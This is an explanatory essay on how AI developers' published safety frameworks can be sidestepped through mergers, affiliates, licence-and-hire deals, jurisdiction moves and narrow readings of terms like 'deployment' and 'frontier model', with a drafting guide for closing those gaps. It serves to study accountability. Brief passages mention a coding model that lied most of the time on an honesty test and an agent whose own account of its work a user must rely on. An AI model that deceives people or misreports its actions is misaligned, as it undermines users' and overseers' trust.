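# How AI Safety Commitments Are Escaped Through Restructuring, Affiliates and Reinterpretation, and How to Close the Exits

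## What a locked safety commitment is and how it can be escaped without being broken

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated danger level. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks published by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

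A company that writes its own policy can usually rewrite it. An entrenched commitment is one that its maker cannot change alone or by its ordinary procedure, because a charter or contract restricts changes or because a regulator or other outside body must approve them. Entrenchment protects the wording, but the company can still arrange its affairs so that the wording no longer applies to anything it does. Such an arrangement is called an exit because it ends the commitment's practical effect without openly amending or plainly breaching it.

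### What a framework promises

Most frameworks take an if-then form: if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat.

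OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the duty begins during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document containing these commitments (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

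Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision.

The promises also differ in how much they leave to judgment. As one of its conditions for release, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, requires a system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry test. OpenAI's standard, "sufficiently minimize", has no number. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether OpenAI has met it, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the advice. A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret, but it covers only what the test measures.

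### Where a promise can be locked

A policy document offers the weakest lock. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to its safety framework, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects directors to Anthropic's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board can approve a change even if the trustees object. Neither framework is therefore an entrenched commitment.

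Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes marked-up copies that show what changed. The April 2026 version gave the trustees the power to approve one thing, the choice of outside experts who review the company's risk reports. But under the policy's own terms, the board only has to consult the trustees before amending it, so the board can remove that power without their approval.

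A corporate charter, the founding document that a company files with the state, is harder to change. Changing it requires a formal vote, and the charter can also require the consent of others, such as a body of trustees.

A contract gives the other party a say in changes and a right to sue. But both parties can agree to drop a clause, and an investor or customer may gain from dropping it. Members of the public who hoped to benefit from the clause usually have no legal claim.

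A regulator can attach a condition to something the company needs, such as approval of a merger or the settlement of an investigation. The company then has to ask the regulator to lift the condition, so the commitment stays locked only as long as the regulator is willing to refuse.

Only a legislature can change a statute, but a statute may let the company decide what it promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. A developer that ignores its framework breaks state law, but it still chooses most of what the framework contains. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has stricter substantive requirements. Signatories may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable,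 though they define the risk tiers themselves.

The protection a statute offers also depends on which document it covers. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements that differ from it in separate compliance documents, so California may not be able to enforce a promise made in the policy.

### The company law behind the exits

A company is a legal person separate from the people who own and run it, with its own assets, contracts and debts. A promise it makes binds the company, not its shareholders, its chief executive or another company with the same owners.

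A parent is a company that controls another company, its subsidiary, usually by holding most of the votes. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same person or company controls both. The law treats each company as a separate legal person, even when they all have the same directors and engineers.

This separation comes with limited liability. Shareholders, including a parent company, can lose what they invested, but creditors normally cannot pursue them for more. Courts rarely make exceptions ("piercing the corporate veil"), and mostly do so where the owners used the company as a sham or to commit fraud. These rules have a legitimate purpose, since few people would invest in a business if they could lose their homes over its debts. They also allow a corporate group to have one company make a promise while another holds the money, staff and computers.

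Who can amend a charter depends on where the company is incorporated and on the charter itself. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the board normally proposes an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, unless the charter sets a higher bar. A founder with most of the votes can therefore give shareholder approval alone. Bylaws, the internal rules that rank below the charter, are easier to change, and the board can often do it without a shareholder vote. A drafter who uses a charter to lock a safety commitment has to protect both the commitment and the clause that locks it. Otherwise the owners can delete that clause and then rewrite the commitment.

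Two corporate forms come up often in AI:

- A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it. It can earn money, and it can own ordinary companies. If its purpose is charitable, US law ties its assets to that purpose, and the state attorney general can go to court to protect them.
- A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. It has shareholders, can pay dividends and can be sold. Directors who have weighed the purpose may still decide to launch a risky product, so PBC status does not by itself lock in any particular safety promise.

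### Amendment, breach, exit and ordinary change

In an open amendment, the maker of a promise changes its text by the stated procedure and tells the public. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic openly replaced its framework with a version that dropped its commitment to pause when it could not put required safeguards in place, and it published its reasons (Anthropic, 2026).

In giving those reasons, Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the safeguards for its higher danger levels in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Such a definition would have been an exit, because the pause commitment would have remained in the policy but very little could have triggered it.

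A plain breach is doing what the text forbids while the text still applies, such as deploying a High model without the safeguards the framework requires. People sometimes disagree about whether a company has breached a commitment or amended it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments in February 2026.

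Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more forgiving. They note that a footnote in the earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards, so the pause had always been conditional. They also accept that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The text supports calling the change an amendment rather than a breach, because the old policy let the board revise it after consulting the Trust. That distinction may matter little to people who had relied on the pause, and their position is the main argument for entrenching a promise at the start.

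Ordinary business changes can also weaken a promise. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required the company to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. As the company hires, 200 people become a smaller share of the staff, which weakens the internal check even if nobody intends it.

An exit allows the activity a commitment was meant to restrain to go ahead unrestrained, even though the text remains in force and nobody has done what it forbids. One way to distinguish an exit from ordinary change is to ask whether the company would have done the same thing if it had never made the commitment. Outsiders will often find that hard to answer because the evidence is in the company's own files.

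Entrenching a commitment makes exits more tempting. A company that can rewrite its policy at the next board meeting has little reason to set up a subsidiary to avoid it, but if trustees can veto the rewrite, a subsidiary may be worth the legal fees.

### Five families of exit, tried on an invented lab

Northlab is an invented AI developer. Its published framework contains this promise: "Northlab will not deploy a model rated High until the safeguards listed in this framework are in place." Under Northlab's charter, independent trustees must approve any change to the promise. The framework does not define "deploy", mention any other company, or cover mergers, sales or relocation.

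This commitment is entrenched, and it is fairly strong compared with the real frameworks above. It still has five kinds of exit, none of which involves asking the trustees to approve a change to the promise.

**Changing the form.** A company can convert to another legal form or merge into a new company with a different charter. OpenAI's conversion is the best-known case in AI. Northlab's board and shareholders could adopt a new charter that leaves out the trustees. The wording of the promise would stay the same, but the board could then change it alone.

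**Moving the work to another entity.** A developer can train or release a model through an affiliate or partner that never made the promise. After an acquisition, such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI, it can also use another part of the buyer's group. Northlab, for example, could have a sister company train and release the next High model, so that Northlab itself would deploy nothing. Anthropic guards against one version of this internally by having its Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with its policy.

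**Splitting the company.** A split creates one or more successors, companies that take over another company's business, assets or models. Texas and some other places allow a divisive merger, in which one company splits into two or more and chooses which of them takes each asset and liability. Northlab could leave the framework, the trustees and its old models in one company and put the new model, the engineers and the computers in another.

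**Moving jurisdiction.** Reincorporation changes which state or country's company law governs a corporation, even if no staff or computers move. A developer can also move its operations to escape a statute or regulator. Northlab could keep the outside trustees' veto in its charter but reincorporate in a country whose courts will not enforce it.

**Reinterpreting the terms.** This exit requires no transaction. Every framework depends on trigger terms, such as "deployment" or "frontier model", that determine whether a duty applies, and the company that made the promise usually interprets it too. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Someone has to make these calls, but the company has a stronger incentive to decide that a duty doesn't apply. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications for the 2026 revision: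 the company had an incentive under the old policy not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because a declaration would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Meta's framework, as METR recorded it in December 2025, shows how interpreting a commitment can lead to rewriting it. If a model appears to reach the critical threshold, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other barriers to a catastrophe remain. If they do, Meta adds new threat scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. This may be sound risk analysis, but it also means Meta can change the threshold in response to a model crossing it.

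Broader wording leaves less room for this. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) applies to models that a developer will "develop, make available on the market, or use", so a company could not avoid it just by keeping a model in-house. Northlab's promise uses only the word "deploy", so the company could supply a High model to several hundred paying customers as a "research preview" and claim it had not deployed anything.

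## Establishing which companies a commitment binds

Because a promise binds only the company that makes it, a reader has to know exactly which company that is. Drafters often leave this vague because everyone inside a company knows who "we" are. An outsider has to work it out from documents:

1. Find the legal person making the promise. Its full name will end in something like "Inc.", "LLC" or "PBC". If the framework gives only a brand, the terms of service usually identify the company that contracts with users, and a state business register shows whether that company still exists.
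2. List its parent, its sisters (the parent's other subsidiaries), its own subsidiaries and any company the group has bought. Securities filings and merger agreements are the best sources.
3. List the partners that build models with it or receive models from it.
4. Ask whether each company on the list trains, modifies, holds or serves the models.

A commitment has a gap if it leaves out a company that trains, modifies, holds or serves models. A company that trains models can produce one that the commitment never covered. A company that modifies a model can remove its safeguards through further training. A company that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can pass them on. A company that serves a model decides who gets access and which filters run. A sister company that does none of these things can safely be left out.

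The answers go out of date whenever the group changes, as xAI's did several times in 2026.

### The company behind xAI's framework

xAI (2026) identifies itself as "xAI LLC" in the framework it put into effect on 30 June 2026. The framework adopts the EU code's condition that a model's systemic risks must be acceptable. It covers "xAI's frontier AI models, such as Grok", the company's chatbot and model family. It mentions no parent or affiliate, although SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had owned xAI for almost five months by then. It mentions companies that pass Grok on to their own customers only as a source of feedback about incidents.

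The previous version, last updated on 30 December 2025, used only the name "xAI" (xAI, 2025). A reader could have argued that this meant Musk's whole AI business, whichever company ran it. The legal name in the new version makes that argument harder.

Two other changes matter to anyone relying on the December version. The June version refers to the EU's code of practice instead of stating that it complies with California's frontier AI law, and it omits the limit of 1 in 20 answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions.

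The framework also has no rule for deciding which models count as "xAI's frontier AI models" if another company in the group owns a model or trains the next one.

### How SpaceX bought xAI

In a direct merger, the buyer absorbs the target, including its debts and contracts. SpaceX used a triangular merger, which is made through an intermediate company and commonly leaves the target as a separate subsidiary. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) sets out two steps, both scheduled for 2 February 2026.

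SpaceX first created two companies in Nevada, K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., the parent company of the xAI group. X.AI Holdings Corp. survived as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, and its shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each of their shares.

Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. This time the corporation ceased to exist, and the surviving company took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

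xAI LLC, the company named in the safety framework, was not a party to the agreement. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* infers from Nevada filings that the holding company sat above two operating companies, one for AI and one for the social network X. On that reading, the merger changed the owner at the top but left the operating companies in place, so xAI LLC's earlier commitments still applied to it. SpaceX had made no commitments of its own.

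A promise in the holding company's charter would have fared worse, because the first merger replaced that company's articles and bylaws and the second ended the company itself. (xAI had already dropped its PBC status in 2024.) According to the agreement, X.AI Holdings Corp.'s sole director approved the deal and recommended it to the stockholders. A drafter who puts a promise in a charter therefore needs to know which company the charter belongs to and whether that company could disappear in a merger.

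The structure also left xAI's debts, legal liabilities and contracts with the subsidiary, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*. This helped insulate SpaceX, the new parent, from investigations and lawsuits, including a European investigation into sexualized deepfakes made with Grok.

### What the lenders had written down

xAI's lenders had a more carefully drafted promise than the public did. The company had inherited $12 billion of debt from X and had since borrowed at least $5 billion more. Debt contracts of this kind often contain a change-of-control clause, which lets lenders demand repayment if somebody new takes over the borrower. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that the two-step structure avoided triggering xAI's debt covenants, so it did not have to repay bondholders at the time of the merger.

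It might not have had to repay them anyway. Change-of-control clauses commonly exempt "permitted holders", a list of owners whose purchase does not count as a takeover. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, said xAI's definition included Musk, as principal investor, and his affiliates. SpaceX would presumably count as an affiliate, so it could buy xAI without giving the lenders the right to demand repayment.

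The lenders' contract thus covered an event that xAI's safety framework does not address. It also shows that affiliate wording can release a company as well as bind it. Treating Musk's companies as one group removed a protection in the debt contract, but the same treatment in a safety commitment could extend the duty to SpaceX. A drafter has to check what the text says follows from being an affiliate, because the word alone does not determine whether a company is bound.

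### Who runs the AI work now

SpaceX's filings for its stock market listing answer this question for investors only at the group level. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "we" and "our" normally mean SpaceX and its consolidated subsidiaries. Grok is "our family of frontier models", and the Colossus data center in Memphis is also "our" facility. The company reports Grok, X and its AI computing as one "AI segment".

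A segment is a reporting category in a group's accounts and has no legal existence. The filing shows that the group makes Grok, but the word "our" does not show which company employs the researchers or owns the weights. The filing does show that Musk has the final say. He is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and can decide any matter that needs shareholder approval.

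SOC Investment Group, a shareholder organisation, complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX's IPO filing also failed to mention the exodus of xAI co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

The names then changed repeatedly. On 6 May 2026, Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become "the AI products from SpaceX", according to Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026). Six days later, business customers were still signing contracts with X.AI LLC under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026). The June framework also used the old company name. Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that the business rebranded as SpaceXAI in early July.

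By 27 October, the name of the company that consumers contracted with had changed again. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) identifies the provider of Grok as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company based in Austin. Under xAI's April terms, consumers had contracted with X.AI LLC, also a Nevada company.

If SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC is the old company with a new name, the framework still binds it, because renaming a company does not change its obligations. If it is a different company, the framework binds it only if it adopted the framework or took over the old company's obligations. The terms of service do not show which it is, but Nevada's business register should.

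The same terms show how easily a contract can cover a whole corporate group. Users agree to protect SpaceXSI's "parents, subsidiaries and affiliates" against legal claims. In another clause, the company and its affiliates claim ownership of the service, so some of the rights in Grok could belong to a company outside the framework.

Applying the four questions to the group gives the following picture.

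| Company | Relation to xAI LLC | Known connection with the models |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Same company renamed, or a replacement | Supplies Grok to consumers |
| X.AI Holdings LLC | Parent | Probably only owns the operating companies |
| SpaceX | Parent of the whole group | Reports Grok and Colossus as the group's own |
| X | Sister | Offers Grok under X's own terms |
| Cursor | Partner, later bought by SpaceX | Helped launch Grok 4.5 |
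| GitHub | Outside partner | Offers Grok in its Copilot coding tool |

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, went from partner to subsidiary within months, so a list of SpaceX's partners made in June 2026 would have been wrong by September. Cursor was still a "soon-to-be subsidiary" when it and SpaceXAI introduced the Grok 4.5 model, according to Peers in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor's team announced that it would join SpaceXAI, The Signal reported.

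The data centers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company can own computers without developing the models trained on them. On the day Musk announced that xAI would dissolve, for example, the company also announced that Anthropic would use its Colossus 1 supercomputer.

Regulators face the same uncertainty about a company's boundaries. SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into Grok's sexualized images. According to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), it was unclear whether all of SpaceX could be shut out or only xAI.

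### Ordinary reasons for keeping companies separate

None of this shows that SpaceX arranged the merger to escape a safety commitment. M&A lawyers told Reuters that buyers commonly use triangular mergers, and the tax reasons for this one are easy to identify.

According to TaxProf Blog, the first merger alone would have been tax-free only if xAI kept "substantially all" of its property and its shareholders exchanged control of the company, meaning 80% of it, for SpaceX voting stock. The merger agreement let people who worked for xAI choose $75.46 a share in cash, and paying them cash made both conditions harder to meet.

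Adding the second merger lets US tax authorities treat the two steps as a single direct merger. The rules for a direct merger are looser, allowing up to 60% of the price to be paid in something other than stock. TaxProf Blog suggested this explanation before the agreement was public. The published agreement confirmed it by citing the 2001 tax ruling that allows the arrangement.

xAI also needed money. Its AI segment, including X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and capital spending of $12.7 billion, according to Tunguz, in *spacex s1 analysis*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt and scant revenue beside SpaceX's. An xAI investor told IFR that a company reliant on constant fundraising would suddenly have access to a lot of capital. Bondholders seem to have agreed: xAI bonds trading at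 107 cents on the dollar before the merger reached 113.5 within days of it.

Escaping the safety framework would have been a poor reason for a $250 billion deal, because xAI could change the framework whenever it liked, and did so in June. The tax and financing explanations are much more convincing.

A separate AI company can help a regulator by making it clear which company to inspect and fine. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX's first listing document linked the risks from the EU's AI Act and from the California and New York laws to its xAI subsidiary. Extending every AI duty to the whole group would also burden businesses unrelated to the models, such as rocket launches.

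The June framework does not cover SpaceX, however, whether SpaceX wanted that result or never thought about it. A reader checking scope can ignore motive and ask which companies handle the models.

### How other developers describe themselves

Most large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, write their frameworks under a brand name. This works while one company does nearly everything, but in a corporate group it leaves room to dispute which companies are bound. At OpenAI, for instance, a nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation, which has its own subsidiaries, so a promise by "OpenAI" could refer to any or all of them.

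The Frontier Safety Framework is in the name of Google DeepMind, an AI division of Google, which is a subsidiary of Alphabet. Alphabet also owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that developed the biology model AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind. A commitment in the division's name does not make clear whether it covers a jointly developed model. A commitment in Alphabet's name, covering every company it controls, would remove this ambiguity.

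Amazon's February 2025 framework applies to models that Amazon itself develops. Amazon also sells access to other companies' models, including Anthropic's, through its cloud service Bedrock. Responsibility for those models therefore stays mainly with their developers. Microsoft's framework, published the same month, focuses on Microsoft's own most advanced models, although many Microsoft products are built on OpenAI models.

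This division makes some sense because the developer knows how it trained the model and can test it before anyone else has it. But the seller often controls the filters, customer accounts and monitoring. If each company's framework covers only the models it developed, nobody has promised to run those controls properly on a licensed model.

Meta's AI work is closely tied to the parent company, so a promise by "Meta" leaves out fewer sister companies. But Meta has published the weights of many of its Llama models for anyone to download. People who modify those weights are not affiliates or contractual partners in any useful sense, so a scope clause cannot bind them. Meta can keep a promise about what they do only by acting before it releases the weights.

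### Licensed models and hired teams

A partner can release a model before the developer's checks are complete. In June 2024, The New York Times reported an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, of a trial in India in late 2022. He said Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing an early GPT-4 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that some users in the trial had received results from it.

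OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint procedure, but by this account Microsoft already had the model and could start a test without asking. A developer that wants its commitment to cover a partner needs the partner to agree to it in the license, preferably before the developer hands over the weights. The developer can also run the model on its own computers, so that it can cut off the partner's access.

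In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a startup's leaders and much of its staff, and pays to license its technology. The work moves to the large company, but the startup still exists under its own name, and its commitments stay with it. The large company does not inherit them because it has not acquired the startup.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup he had co-founded, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license. Google made similar deals with the chatbot company Character.AI that August and the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025.

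Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months after its deal with Microsoft had taken most of the people needed to carry them out, and it was not among the companies whose frameworks METR later counted. The damage was limited because Microsoft had signed the same commitments and published its own framework. If the buyer had been a company without a framework, the same people could have continued their work with no published commitment.

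The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger under its rules, because Microsoft had acquired the team together with its know-how. It then cleared the deal on competition grounds. A safety commitment could use a similar test to bind a company that acquires a team and its technology, even when no shares change hands.

### How state laws define the developer

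California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as any person, including a company, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate can be linked to the developer directly or through other companies.

Affiliates therefore count toward whether a developer is large, but they do not take on its duties. A large frontier developer's parent needs its own safety framework only if the parent has itself trained a frontier model. A sister company that sells the developer's model but has not trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer.

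New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a revenue test modelled on California's, with the same $500 million threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, but later amendments replaced that test. New York has also opened a register for large frontier developers, which should make it easier to find the company that accepts the duties.

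Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also places its main duties on large frontier developers, which must undergo annual independent audits from 2028. If other companies hold a subsidiary's models and computers, its auditor will need access to those companies too, or the audit will cover only the subsidiary.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A parent that commissions a model from a subsidiary and sells it under the parent's brand could therefore be the provider. Branding matters legally in the EU in a way it does not in California, so xAI's change of name to SpaceXAI may deserve closer examination under EU law.

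### A worked example with a $500 million threshold

Suppose Northlab has trained a frontier model and earned $120 million last year. A parent company controls it, and the parent's other businesses earned $16 billion.

On its own, Northlab reaches 24% of California's threshold. It would still be a frontier developer, with lighter duties such as publishing a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and reporting critical safety incidents. It would not have to publish a safety framework.

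Counting affiliates changes the result:

$120 million + $16,000 million = $16,120 million

This is about 32 times the threshold, so Northlab is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. It would still be one if the parent's $16 billion already included Northlab's revenue. The parent has no framework duty of its own because it has trained no models.

SpaceX's real figures show why the affiliate rule is useful. According to Tunguz, the group had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, including $3.2 billion from its AI segment. The AI segment's revenue includes advertising and subscriptions on X, so it doesn't show how much the company behind Grok earned, but under the affiliate rule nobody needs that figure. The merger probably made no difference to the test, because SpaceX says it and xAI were already under common control.

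The result depends on control. If the parent sold most of its shares in Northlab and no longer controlled it, the parent's $16 billion would no longer count and Northlab's total would fall back to $120 million. SB 53 sets no percentage at which control begins, so a court might have to decide whether a 30% shareholder that appoints most of the directors controls the lab. Timing could also cause disputes, because the definition refers to the previous year's revenue and does not explain how to treat a parent that bought or sold the lab in the meantime.

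Now suppose the parent keeps Northlab and sets up a new subsidiary, Newlab, to train the next model. Although Newlab has no revenue, it becomes a large frontier developer under the statute once training begins, because its affiliates earned $16,120 million. But Newlab must publish only its own framework. That framework can leave out Northlab's promise about High models, and Northlab's trustees have no vote on it.

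## Fixing the words that trigger the duty: "deployment", "frontier model" and "release"

Even if Northlab's promise bound every company in its group, it would apply only when a High model was deployed. A company that reads the promise narrowly can avoid the duty without changing its wording by classifying the event as something else. It might call the release a preview or say that the model is not a frontier model. Outsiders often find out only when a document they expected does not appear.

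### Calling a release "experimental" or a "preview"

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's limitations and safety testing. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this violated commitments Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. The 2023 commitment called for reports on "all new significant model public releases". The critics counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as released because the public was already using it.

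Google called it an experimental release and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate". Google had used the label before. According to a footnote in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of these documents, the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after launching the model. In it, the company promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series was "made generally available". It also promised reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". On 9 May, Google replaced the second promise with a general note that it might update its model cards. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the six-page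 card "meager".

A longer report followed in late June. Fortune (2025) reported that in August, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust and asked it to define "deployment".

Google eventually published the documents, so the dispute is mainly about timing. One practical reason to wait is that a preview model can change every few weeks, so a full report would soon be out of date. But people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. If the duty starts at "general availability", the company can offer a model to the public for months before the duty applies, and only the company decides when the preview ends.

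### Limiting who gets access

For its "research preview" with several hundred paying customers, Northlab relies on a similar argument that a release to a small group is not a deployment. But the group's size is a poor guide to the risk, because one customer could build the model into an app with a million users, and a single malicious customer might cause serious harm.

Limited releases can also be a safety measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to offer the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and expand access for defensive work later. A commitment that treated all early testing as a full public release would discourage this. It is better to list the safeguards required at each level of access than to make them all depend on the definition of one word.

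### Deciding that a model is not a "frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, its name for a model's safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

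OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework the next day. The new version covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term.

Under OpenAI's argument, "frontier" is a relative term, so a model can lose the status as soon as its developer has a better one. The developer could then release its second-best model without a report, even if that model was stronger than anything it had reported on a year earlier. A separate report would add little if the model were weaker in every respect that matters for safety, but OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models at programming.

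xAI made a similar argument about a model's purpose. Its August 2025 framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

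Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group The Midas Project, replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act as agents. The objection is fair because a coding agent can run commands on a user's computer, and the user relies on the agent's account of what it did.

### Treating an update as the same model

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

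When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

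The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Gallagher compares the 84.6% with the standard Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%, but the earlier Deep Think mode had already scored 45.1%. The score still almost doubled between the two Deep Think versions. Google's framework refers to an increase in performance, so it should not matter whether the increase came from a new model or from letting the old model run longer.

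OpenAI's list of covered deployments includes incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Taken alone, that phrase could leave out a large increase that OpenAI had predicted, or a long series of small ones. The general rule above the list covers any update with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. A drafter should say that the general rule prevails over the listed examples.

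Anthropic's 2025 policy was more specific and required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if no single update was large.

### Reading separate conditions as cumulative

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, its safety framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment".

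The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI went ahead without those safeguards and so violated its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the allegation and OpenAI's response.

In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

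The two readings differ by one condition:

- Critics' reading: High cyber capability triggers the safeguards.
- OpenAI's reading: High cyber capability and long-range autonomy together trigger the safeguards.

The framework's wording favors the critics' reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the description of the risk, while the separate column listing required safeguards does not mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI can reply that the risk description explains why the safeguards exist. The framework also discusses misalignment safeguards in its entry on long-range autonomy, but that entry calls for a report on those safeguards whenever a model is High in any tracked category.

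The facts about autonomy were uncertain too. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its own cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations.

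OpenAI treated these two uncertainties differently. It labeled the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, although it had no definitive evidence. It also had no reliable test for autonomy, but decided that the condition was not met.

The choice of reading mattered in practice because OpenAI was monitoring internal use only after the fact, which it wrote would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The company told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

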